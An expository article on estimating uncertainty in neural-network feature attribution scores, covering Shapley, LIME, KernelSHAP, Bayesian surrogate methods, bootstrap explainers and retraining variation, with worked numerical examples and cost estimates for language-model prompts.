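# Uncertainty estimates for feature attribution in neural networks

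## What does an attribution score measure, and what can be uncertain about it?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number for its influence on that output. These parts, called features, may be pixels in an image, columns in a table of loan applicants or words in a sentence. Developers and auditors use the numbers to find out why a network refused a loan or wrote a particular word, and they often read them as a ranking of what mattered most. Most methods return one number per feature, without a margin of error.

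A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The attribution score of "France" is a number that measures how much that token contributed to the 0.9.

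### Five ways to compute a score

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the chosen next token, $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, and $d$ is the number of input tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives token-level versions of the first three scores below. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the other two and compares all five.

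The gradient score is

$$A_i^{\text{grad}} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert ,$$

the rate at which the probability changes when the embedding of token $i$ moves slightly and everything else stays put.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as all-zero embeddings:

$$A_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

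It accumulates the effect of the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input.

Single-token ablation is the probability lost on removing token $i$:

$$A_i^{\text{abl}} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) .$$

LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate model around one input, removes many random subsets of tokens and regresses the resulting outputs on the pattern of removal:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 .$$

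Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is kept and 0 if it is masked, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to masked inputs that resemble the original, and the coefficient $\phi_i$ is token $i$'s attribution score. LIME usually adds a penalty to keep the surrogate simple.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

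which is the average change in output when feature $i$ arrives, taken over all orders in which the features in the full set $N$ could arrive.

These formulas measure different things, as a function of two numbers shows. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature 1/2. The gradient is 1 for each feature. Ablation also gives each feature 1, since setting either to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation scores sum to 2 although the output is only 1. The LIME-style regression, fitted by least squares over the four possible masks, gives each feature 1/2 if all masks count equally, and the coefficients approach 1 as the weight on the mask that removes both features falls to zero. All of these scores are calculated correctly. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value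 satisfy completeness, which means their scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, while the other scores generally do not.

### Attention logits and attention weights

Language models of the transformer type contain another set of numbers that look like attribution scores. At each position in the text, a component called an attention head compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from every position up to and including it. The scaled dot product of query and key is the attention logit $s_j$ of token $j$. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

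$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Suppose the text is "cats chase mice", with one token per word, and at the last position an attention head computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the logit of "chase" changes the logits to 2, 2 and 0 and the weights to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. All three weights change because they must sum to 1. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave the weights unchanged. A number added to a logit in this way is called an attention bias. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) learns one bias for each input token and uses the learned values as attribution scores.

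Attention weights can be used directly as scores, without a separate learning step, but Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider raw weights unfaithful to what the model does. One reason is that a head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token, so a large weight on a very short vector changes the output very little. Sarpong and Commey add that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction.

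### An interval needs a target

Suppose a method reports a score of 0.30 for "France", with an interval from 0.29 to 0.31. The interval means that some quantity probably lies in that range, but we can't interpret it until we know which quantity. This is called the target quantity. It might be the exact Shapley value of "France" for this prompt and network, with a stated rule for what replaces a removed token. The estimation error is the difference between 0.30 and that exact value, and more computation can usually reduce it.

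Someone else may care less about this network than about the data and the training procedure. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so a second run yields a somewhat different network. If $f_m$ is the network that training seed $m$ produces, there are at least two candidate targets:

$$\phi_i(f_{m_0}, x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_m\big[\phi_i(f_m, x)\big].$$

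The first describes the one network $m_0$ in use, and the second is an average over all the networks that training could have produced. For example, five retrained copies might give "France" exact scores of 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.49. The interval from 0.29 to 0.31 may be good for the network in use yet give almost no information about the next copy's score. A tight interval around the average of the five wouldn't describe any single copy either, because an average can be known precisely even when the copies' scores are far apart.

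The same choice arises in data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples instead of its input features. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that the standard methods in that field predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, and proposes a separate task for explaining one particular trained model. For feature attribution, the choice depends on the purpose. An auditor examining a loan refusal needs to explain the network that refused the loan, whereas a biologist using the scores to learn which genes matter has little interest in a network trained from one particular random seed.

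If $\hat\phi$ is a computed score, $m$ the training seed and $e$ the random seed of the attribution method, a standard identity of probability theory separates the two kinds of variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}_e(\hat\phi \mid m)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\hat\phi \mid m]\big).$$

The first term is sampling noise within a network, which goes to zero for a consistent estimator as the number of samples grows. The second is variation between networks, or model uncertainty, which taking more samples within one network does not reduce.

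### Where the uncertainty comes from

Finite sampling is the most familiar source of uncertainty. An exact Shapley value requires the network's output for all $2^d$ subsets of features, which is too many to compute for a prompt of ordinary length, so practical estimators use a random sample of subsets. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines SHAP, the most widely used group of Shapley estimators. In its opening example, a network refuses a loan. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while another run on the same network and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three.

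This is an extreme case, though. For the same type of network on the same credit dataset, the top-ranked feature stayed first in about 96 to 97% of runs, compared with 70% on a larger loan dataset, Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues link the changes in ranking to scores that are close together, so that small errors can change their order. A Bayesian surrogate model can express this kind of error as a credible interval.

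Attribution scores can also vary with the training run. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports an experiment with recurrent networks trained on data from four online courses. Changing the random seed of training led to large variation in the feature importance scores, while changing only the seed of the explanation step for a fixed network led to minor variation. This pattern may not hold for other datasets. When Hwang and colleagues varied the two seeds separately, the training seed generally caused more disagreement on their two small datasets (392 and 988 rows), and the explanation step caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 rows each). Comparing scores across an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task, shows the variation from training.

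The training data are also a sample. *RoSHAP* (2026) repeats the attribution on resampled data to get a distribution for each score, and leaves model-level randomness to future work. So two papers that both offer a distribution of scores may be describing different distributions.

An attribution score can also depend on small details of the input. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, a function that a small network can compute exactly. The gradient attributes the output entirely to the first feature at $(1.01, 1.00)$ and entirely to the second at $(1.00, 1.01)$, although the output is 1.01 at both points. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, compute functions made of many flat pieces joined at edges, and the gradient jumps at each edge. Sarpong and Commey summarise published attacks that exploit this geometry, in which a barely visible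 change to an image substantially alters the attribution map but leaves the prediction almost intact. A score computed for one input may therefore not hold for others that a user would regard as the same, such as versions of a photograph with slightly different sensor noise.

The choice of method or baseline can change attribution scores even when nothing is random. In the example of $f=x_1x_2$, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the integrated gradients from $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(0, 1)$ for the same network and input, because the first feature no longer differs from its reference value. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, traces such disagreement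 to the settings within a method as well as the choice of method.

It is debatable whether "uncertainty" is the right word for disagreement between attribution scores computed under different settings. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement reflects the settings and is not evidence about the model, which seems right as long as someone states the baseline. A problem arises when nobody has a good reason to prefer one baseline to another. One can average the scores over many baselines, but this defines a new target quantity rather than improving the estimate of the old one.

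Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP scores can agree across reruns and still differ from the scores computed with the full data. SHAP fills in removed features with values from a set of background rows, and a common way to steady the results is to replace a random set of rows with a K-means summary of the data. This made reruns agree much better. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of the explanations that used the summary differed from a full-data reference in their top three features by more than the study's threshold, compared with 6% of those that used random rows. Using the summary changes the quantity being estimated, so the reruns agreed on a different target.

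Where a method learns its scores, the optimiser is a source as well. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists stochastic optimisation among the causes of inconsistent attributions, alongside sampling and the choice of settings. Consider a method that searches for a mask which lowers the output while removing as little of the input as possible. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the fractions of each feature that remain, and minimise

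$$m_1 m_2 + \lambda\,(2 - m_1 - m_2), \qquad 0<\lambda<1 .$$

The lowest possible value is $\lambda$, and two masks attain it. One removes the first feature and keeps the second, and the other does the reverse. A gradient-based search can reach either mask, depending on where it starts. One run would therefore indicate that only the first feature matters and another that only the second does, even though both had converged. With a more complicated objective, a run may also stop before it reaches any minimum.

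### A precise answer can leave most of this open

Integrated gradients involves no random sampling. Its only approximation is replacing the integral with a sum over typically 20 to 300 points on the line from baseline to input. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$ with baseline 0, where the exact score is $1-e^{-5}\approx 0.9933$. (The plain gradient there is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out, so a gradient score would make the feature look almost irrelevant.) Evaluating the integrand at the midpoints of 20 equal steps gives 0.9907, and 300 steps give 0.9933. The estimation error is below 0.3% with 20 steps, and a second run returns the same number.

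Completeness provides a check on the sum of the scores, which must equal $f(x)-f(x')$. This check can miss errors that cancel between features. It also can't distinguish between paths, because any other smooth path from the same baseline to the same input produces the same total with a different split. The score is nearly exact for this network, input, baseline and path, but retraining the network, slightly changing the input or choosing a different baseline may change it. An interval that covered only the numerical error would have almost no width, and a reader could easily mistake that for strong evidence that the feature matters.

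### Uncertainty attribution is a different task

Uncertainty estimates for attributions are easily confused with uncertainty attributions, which belong to a related line of research. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an uncertainty attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributes to the uncertainty of the prediction. If a network gives similar probabilities to 4 and 9 for a handwritten digit, an ordinary attribution marks the strokes that support 9, while an uncertainty attribution marks the smudge that makes the digit hard to read.

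Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, start from several sampled networks and split the uncertainty of their combined prediction into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x,D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I[y,\theta\mid x,D]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

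Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, $I$ is mutual information, $D$ is the training data and $\theta$ is a network's weights. The epistemic part reflects what the model has not learned, and the aleatoric part reflects noise in the data. The method then distributes a chosen part over the pixels so that the pixel scores add up to it. The output is again one number per pixel, without an estimate of how reliable that number is.

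Attributing a prediction's uncertainty to input features can overlap with estimating the uncertainty of an explanation. Schiller and colleagues build on a framework by Bley and colleagues that computes attributions for each member of an ensemble and uses the variance of each feature's score as its uncertainty attribution. The same variance would ordinarily count as uncertainty in the explanation. Schiller and colleagues note that the two interpretations coincide only if the attribution method is linear in the prediction and its scores add up to the prediction. Sampled versions of LIME and SHAP don't meet these conditions because their sampling noise adds variance to the scores that has no counterpart in the predictions.

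Even where the conditions hold, the variances of single features leave out how the scores vary together. If each network's scores sum to its prediction, the variance of the prediction equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of the scores. Suppose one network gives two tokens the scores 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Each score has a variance of 0.04, but the negative covariance cancels this in the sum, so the prediction has no variance. Both networks predict 0.8 while ranking the tokens in opposite orders. Confident predictions can also have unstable explanations in practice. Hwang and colleagues found that on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, SHAP rankings for high-confidence predictions sometimes varied more between runs than rankings for predictions near the decision boundary.

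## How large is the error that comes from sampling perturbations?

Random sampling is the easiest source of uncertainty to measure. Some methods average many random draws, each of which involves running the network on a perturbation, a copy of the input that lacks some of its features. The variation among the draws gives an estimate of the sampling error, and taking more draws reduces that error.

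### The error of an average

One way to estimate Shapley values is to start from an empty prompt and add the tokens one at a time in random order, recording how much the output changes when each token arrives. Every order yields one draw for token $i$, and the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of $m$ such draws. If the draws have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{m}$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

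$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

Suppose the average is 0.30 and $s$ is 0.4. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.04 and the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38. With 400 draws, the standard error is 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.34, so quadrupling the number of draws halves the width. An interval from 0.29 to 0.31 would take about 6,150 draws.

The same formula applies to ablation when a method replaces the removed token with a randomly chosen one and averages over many replacements. Ablation with a fixed mask has no sampling error, because a second run returns the same number.

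The formula can fail when a token matters only in rare circumstances. One example is a network that outputs 1 if all 100 tokens of a prompt are present and 0 otherwise. A token changes the output only when it is added last, so each token's exact Shapley value is 0.01. In a sample of 100 random orders, an average of 37 tokens are never added last. For those tokens every draw is zero, so $s$ is zero and the interval contains only 0, not the true value of 0.01.

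### The variance of KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the Shapley values together with a weighted regression of the LIME type. It gives a subset $S$ of the $d$ features the weight

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

and it forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on the full input and the empty one. With these weights, a regression over all $2^d$ subsets has the Shapley values as its coefficients. In practice KernelSHAP draws $n$ subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out to supply what the method lacked, namely an uncertainty estimate and some guidance on how large $n$ should be.

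As in LIME, the vector $z$ marks which features are present, and $v(z)$ is the network's output on them. The exact solution depends on two averages over subsets:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[z\,(v(z)-v(0))\big].$$

KernelSHAP estimates both from the same sample and then inverts its estimate of $A$, which makes the error of the result hard to analyse. But $A$ does not depend on the network, so Covert and Lee calculate it exactly and estimate only $b$. The resulting estimator $\bar\beta_n$ is unbiased, and for large $n$ its error is approximately normal:

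$$\sqrt{n}\,(\bar\beta_n - \phi) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; C\,\Sigma\,C^\top\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of exact Shapley values, $C$ is a known matrix computed from $A$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $z\,v(z)$, which can be estimated from the runs already made. The variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it does for a simple average.

Being unbiased did not matter much. When Covert and Lee ran the original and unbiased versions 250 times each on one prediction from a census income dataset, variance accounted for almost all of the error in both. The original version had much less variance and virtually no bias, so they recommend it, even though its variance has no comparable formula. They approximate that variance by assuming that it also falls as $1/n$.

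They also recommend sampling in pairs. Whenever the method draws a subset, it also runs the network on the complement, which contains the features that the subset leaves out. Feature $i$ is present in only one of the two, so one of the products $z_i v(z)$ and $(1-z_i)v(1-z)$ is always zero. A subset and its complement have equal weight, so both products have the same mean, and their covariance is $-\big(\mathbb{E}[z_i v(z)]\big)^2$, which is never positive. An average of negatively correlated draws varies less than an average of independent ones. This argument holds for each entry of $b$ and any network. The Shapley estimates combine all the entries, and guaranteeing that pairing reduces their variance requires a stronger condition, which some networks may violate. In the experiments, pairing sped up both versions.

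### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) puts a probability distribution on the surrogate model's coefficients. BayesLIME uses LIME's weights, and BayesSHAP uses KernelSHAP's.

The procedure begins as in LIME, by running the network on $N$ random perturbations and giving each a weight $\pi_x(z)$. It then treats the network's output $y$ as a linear function of the features plus an error:

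$$y = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

The coefficients $\phi$ are the attribution scores. The error term $\epsilon$ is the mismatch between the surrogate and the network, and dividing its variance by the weight allows larger misses on perturbations far from the input. Next come prior distributions for $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$, which Slack and colleagues set to have little influence. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution in closed form:

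$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi,\, \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top W y .$$

The matrix $Z$ has one row per perturbation, $W$ holds the weights on its diagonal, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the prior. The centre $\hat\phi$ is the set of scores that LIME or KernelSHAP would return with these weights and a small penalty on large coefficients. The Bayesian version adds a credible interval around each score without further network runs. For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, the intervals from 100 perturbations overlapped so much that no feature clearly ranked first. With 2,000 perturbations, they were narrow enough to rank the feature "Female" first.

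The network returns the same output every time, so the modeled noise comes from the surrogate's misfit. If the network were exactly linear in the features, nearly any set of perturbations would lead to the same coefficients. When the surrogate cannot match all the outputs, the best-fitting coefficients depend on which perturbations were sampled, which is why the estimated misfit $s^2$ sets the width of the interval.

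The same quantities predict how much more sampling a user needs. After $S$ initial perturbations with average weight $\bar\pi$, the number still to run is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W_{\alpha}/q_\alpha)^2} - S,$$

where $q_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval and $W_\alpha$ is the precision the user asks for. Slack and colleagues call $W_\alpha$ the width of the interval, although in this formula it equals the distance from the centre to one end. Take $S=200$, $s^2=0.04$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. A precision of 0.05 then requires about 290 more perturbations, and a precision of 0.025 about 1,770.

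In a test on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, the intervals were close to the requested size. The number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 per image at the least demanding setting and went up to 20,000 at stricter ones. Using the same number for every image would therefore waste runs on some and leave others with wide intervals.

### A narrow interval around a misleading score

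Slack and colleagues prove that as $N$ grows, the uncertainty of the coefficients goes to zero, while the uncertainty of the error term converges to the misfit of the best linear surrogate.

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a sentence affirms a claim and 0 if it denies the claim. For the input "It is not untrue", with "not" and "un" as separate tokens, it returns 1. Removing either token changes the output to 0, because the sentence becomes "It is untrue" or "It is not true". Removing both leaves "It is true", and the output is 1 again. A linear surrogate with an intercept, fitted to these four versions with equal weights, gives both tokens a coefficient of exactly 0 and is off by 0.5 on every version.

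With $N$ random masks over the two tokens, the standard deviation of each coefficient is about $1/\sqrt N$. The 95% interval is roughly $0 \pm 0.20$ after 100 masks and $0 \pm 0.02$ after 10,000. Removing either token reverses the answer, but an auditor who saw only these intervals would confidently conclude that neither token matters. The exact Shapley values are also 0, so the estimate is correct for its target quantity. The only sign of the problem is the standard deviation of the error term, which stays at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 however many masks are run.

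The weights matter too. If the version with both tokens removed has weight $w$ and the other three have weight 1, each coefficient equals

$$\frac{1-w}{1+3w},$$

which is 0 for $w=1$, 0.2 for $w=0.5$ and 0.69 for $w=0.1$. With enough masks, a credible interval can be as narrow as one likes around any of these values.

A coefficient interval should come with a measure of how closely the surrogate fits the network. BayesLIME provides the posterior density of the surrogate's error, evaluated at zero, which rises as the fit improves. Because this is a density, it can exceed 1 and is hard to interpret alone. The standard deviation of the error, in the units of the network's output, would be easier to interpret.

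### Do the intervals have the right coverage?

To check coverage, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often the intervals contained the value obtained from 10,000 perturbations. They explained the predictions of random forests on the two tabular datasets, a small convolutional network on the digits, and VGG16, a large image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. For images, the features were 20 patches of neighbouring pixels.

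| Data | BayesLIME coverage | BayesSHAP coverage |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| MNIST, seven digits | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

Coverage is close to 95% throughout for BayesLIME, but more than one in ten BayesSHAP intervals miss on both tabular datasets. (The paper's text gives 89.2% as the lowest figure for BayesSHAP, but its results table gives 87.9%.) BayesSHAP's lower coverage may be due to the assumption that the surrogate's errors grow with distance in the way the weights specify, which need not hold for the network.

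The reference values come from the same kind of linear surrogate, fitted to a hundred times as many perturbations. Their sampling error is about a tenth as large, so they are a good standard for estimation error, but they can't be used to detect misfit. In the "not untrue" example, the reference would be very close to 0, so an interval around 0 would count as a success despite the misfit.

Slack and colleagues ran a small test on a function of two variables with known slopes, which is linear within each quadrant of the plane. Scores with narrower intervals were closer to the true slopes. This is encouraging, but a function made of four flat pieces is easy for a linear surrogate to fit. The good coverage also depends on a weak prior. Coverage ranged from 72.2% to 100% across a grid of prior settings for the digit 4.

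### Adding prior knowledge

A strong prior can also be chosen deliberately. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses one because LIME gives inconsistent explanations when time is short. In the paper's example, a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 perturbations of a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, and three runs highlighted noticeably different parts of the image. BayLIME makes the explanations more consistent by including an earlier estimate of the scores, which might come from explanations of similar inputs, another attribution method or a software verification tool.

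For a single feature, with all perturbations weighted equally, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 \;+\; \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta .$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ new perturbations, $w$ is their common weight, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the data. The number $\lambda$ acts as a count of imaginary earlier observations. The user can supply all the prior settings, fit only $\alpha$, or start from a prior mean of zero and fit both $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

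The prior doesn't change from run to run, so giving it more weight makes the runs agree better. It also makes the result less sensitive to LIME's choice of neighbourhood, as Zhao and colleagues point out. But an inaccurate prior can pull the score away from the target. Suppose the target is 0.40, the prior estimate is 0.10, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha w n$ both equal 100. If a sample gives exactly 0.40, the 95% interval without the prior runs from 0.20 to 0.60. With the prior, the score is 0.25 and the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.39, which is narrower but misses the target. Zhao and colleagues report better consistency than LIME, measured by the agreement of feature rankings across runs, but an inaccurate prior can improve consistency while reducing coverage.

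### Training a model to explain

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) does most of its computation in a training phase. It masks each feature of each training example in turn and records how much the network's loss increases. It then rescales the increases to sum to 1 for each example and trains a second network, the explanation model, to predict them from the input. Computing the increases for $N$ examples with $p$ features takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the original network, or about a million runs for 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens. After training, explaining a new input requires running only the explanation model.

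To estimate uncertainty, Schwab and Karlen train $M$ explanation models on bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the training examples. The median of the $M$ predictions is the score, and their quantiles are the ends of the interval. The interval measures how much the explanation would change if the models had been trained on different examples. It does not include errors common to all $M$ models. Such errors are a real possibility because the bootstrap experiment used plain multilayer networks, which Schwab and Karlen found explained images less accurately than a U-net, a network designed for labelling pixels.

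The experiment compared the width of 90% intervals with the error in each pixel's rank on 100 unseen images of digits, looking only at the most important 2.5% of pixels. Schwab and Karlen found that wider intervals went with larger errors. With five models, the correlation was significantly better than for random widths, and with 100 models it was higher still. This supports using the widths to tell the more reliable scores in an image from the less reliable ones. Schwab and Karlen also regard a high correlation as a sign of good calibration, but it does not establish that a 90% interval contains its target 90% of the time, because multiplying every width by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

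### Choosing perturbations that narrow the interval

Each perturbation requires a network run, so it makes sense to choose informative ones. BayesLIME's focused sampling option favours perturbations whose outputs the current surrogate predicts with the most uncertainty. On ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, it stabilised within a few hundred runs, while random sampling took more than 1,000. *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) uses a Gaussian process, a more flexible surrogate that can fit curves, and chooses points that are both uncertain and close to the input.

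Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, derive their selection rule from information theory. Their method, EAGLE, keeps the Bayesian linear surrogate of BayesLIME. It starts with 10 random perturbations, then repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates and runs the network on the 10 with the highest values of

$$\pi_x(z)\; z^\top V z ,$$

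until it has used 500 runs. The factor $z^\top V z$ is large if a candidate bears on combinations of coefficients that are still uncertain, and $\pi_x(z)$ is large if the candidate is close to the input. Focused sampling has no such factor for closeness when it ranks new candidates. If one candidate has $z^\top V z = 0.8$ and weight 0.3, and another has 0.5 and weight 0.9, focused sampling favours the distant candidate, while EAGLE prefers the near one by 0.45 to 0.24.

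The rule follows from the expected drop in entropy of the coefficients, which for this surrogate is $\tfrac12\log\big(1+\pi_x(z)\,z^\top V z\big)$. This expression doesn't include the network's outputs, and $V$ depends only on the perturbations already used, so EAGLE doesn't search for places where the surrogate fits badly.

The experiments covered 50 inputs from each of six datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, Adult Income, simulated gamma-ray telescope data, MNIST and ImageNet. Chugh and colleagues measured stability as the overlap between the top five features in repeated runs, with 1 meaning identical sets. EAGLE scored between 0.78 and 0.86, and BayesLIME between 0.62 and 0.77. EAGLE came first on four datasets and second on the other two. BayLIME scored within about 0.04 of ordinary LIME on all six, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

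EAGLE also needed 22 to 38% fewer runs than BayesLIME to reach the same D-efficiency, a measure of how much the volume of uncertainty has shrunk. This advantage is partly built in, because D-efficiency is calculated from the determinant of $V$ and EAGLE's selection rule reduces that determinant as much as possible at each step.

Selecting perturbations carefully makes more sense for a large network, where each run is slow, than for a small model. On COMPAS, 500 perturbations took EAGLE 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 seconds and LIME 0.11 seconds, because selecting perturbations takes far longer than running a small random forest. If LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of perturbations, it could use about 40,000 random ones in EAGLE's 8.2 seconds, and its sampling error would be about nine times smaller than with 500.

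Chugh and colleagues plot 90% credible intervals for one randomly chosen case from German Credit and one from Adult Income. EAGLE produces the narrowest intervals, which they treat as evidence of better uncertainty estimates, but they report no test of coverage. A narrower interval is better only if it still contains its target at the stated rate, and neither stable rankings nor a small determinant shows that it does.

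When the surrogate does not fit the model, its coefficients depend on which perturbations are sampled, so selective sampling can estimate different scores from random sampling. In the "not untrue" example, a sample that rarely removes both tokens has the same effect as a small $w$ and pushes the two scores from 0 towards 1. Slack and colleagues checked focused sampling for this problem by comparing its scores with those from 10,000 random perturbations. After about 1,000 runs, the absolute differences added up to only about 0.06 over all the features of an image. The paper that introduces EAGLE includes no such comparison. A simple test would be to repeat the method on the same inputs and count how often its intervals contain the scores from a very large random sample.

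The theoretical guarantee for EAGLE bounds the number of runs needed for a given accuracy, but it assumes that the network's outputs are linear in the features plus noise. Chugh and colleagues say this number grows linearly with the number of features $d$, but their bound also contains a constant $\kappa$ that measures how evenly the perturbations cover all directions. Under their assumptions $\kappa$ can't exceed $1/d$, so the bound grows at least as fast as $d^2$, which matters for long inputs.

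### What intervals would cost for a language model

The coverage results above come from tables and images with a few dozen features at most, and EAGLE's one text example is a spam message with coloured words. A prompt to a language model may have hundreds or thousands of tokens. The amounts of computation given below are calculated from the formulas in this section, not measured.

A forward pass is one run of the model over the whole text. For a 100-token prompt, ablating each token once takes 101 passes, including one for the intact prompt. Sampling $m$ random orders for Shapley values takes $99m+2$ passes, since the full and empty prompts are the same for every order. That is 9,902 passes for 100 orders and 39,602 for 400. If $s$, the standard deviation of a token's contribution across orders, is 0.4, estimating each score to within 0.02 at 95% confidence takes about 1,540 orders, or roughly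 152,000 passes.

Regression needs far fewer passes because every random mask provides information about all 100 tokens. If the surrogate's errors in predicting the model's output have a standard deviation of 0.2 and all masks count equally, the formula for $G$ gives a total of about 1,540 passes for the same precision. However, the two procedures estimate different quantities, and regression gives an interval for the coefficient of a linear surrogate that may fit poorly.

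When the response is fixed in advance, one pass gives the probability of every token in it, so the same 1,540 passes yield intervals for each output token, however long the response is. If the model instead writes a new response to every masked prompt, each generated token needs its own pass. A 200-token response would then take about 308,000 passes in total, and the randomness of the generation would add to the error.

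Random masking is also risky with text. Suppose the model gives the right answer only if seven particular tokens are all present. A mask that removes half the tokens at random keeps all seven with probability 1/128, so in 46% of samples of 100 masks, the model never gives the right answer. Every output is then close to zero, and the regression gives every token a score near zero. The interval is extremely narrow because the surrogate fits the sample perfectly, so the error term again does not reflect the error in the scores.

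Removing only 10% of the tokens would keep all seven in 48% of the masks, which would give the regression usable examples. It would also change the quantity being estimated, because the surrogate would describe the model's behaviour on nearly complete prompts. Another option is to mask whole sentences. Schwab and Karlen similarly group neighbouring pixels, because removing a single pixel seldom affects the output. Masking sentences reduces the number of features and leaves more readable text, but the intervals then apply to sentences and don't show which word mattered.

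## Would a retrained network give the same scores?

The intervals above describe one trained network. With enough perturbations they shrink almost to a point, even if a second training run on the same data would have given very different scores. Measuring that variation requires a collection of networks that training could plausibly have produced. One computes each network's attribution scores for the same input, then summarises them for each feature with a mean, a standard deviation or percentiles.

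People commonly get such a collection in one of three ways. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, $p(W\mid D)$, which measures how plausible each setting $W$ is given the training data $D$. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so people sample from an approximation, such as the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Dropout stays on after training, and each random pattern of missing units is treated as a separate network. A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights.

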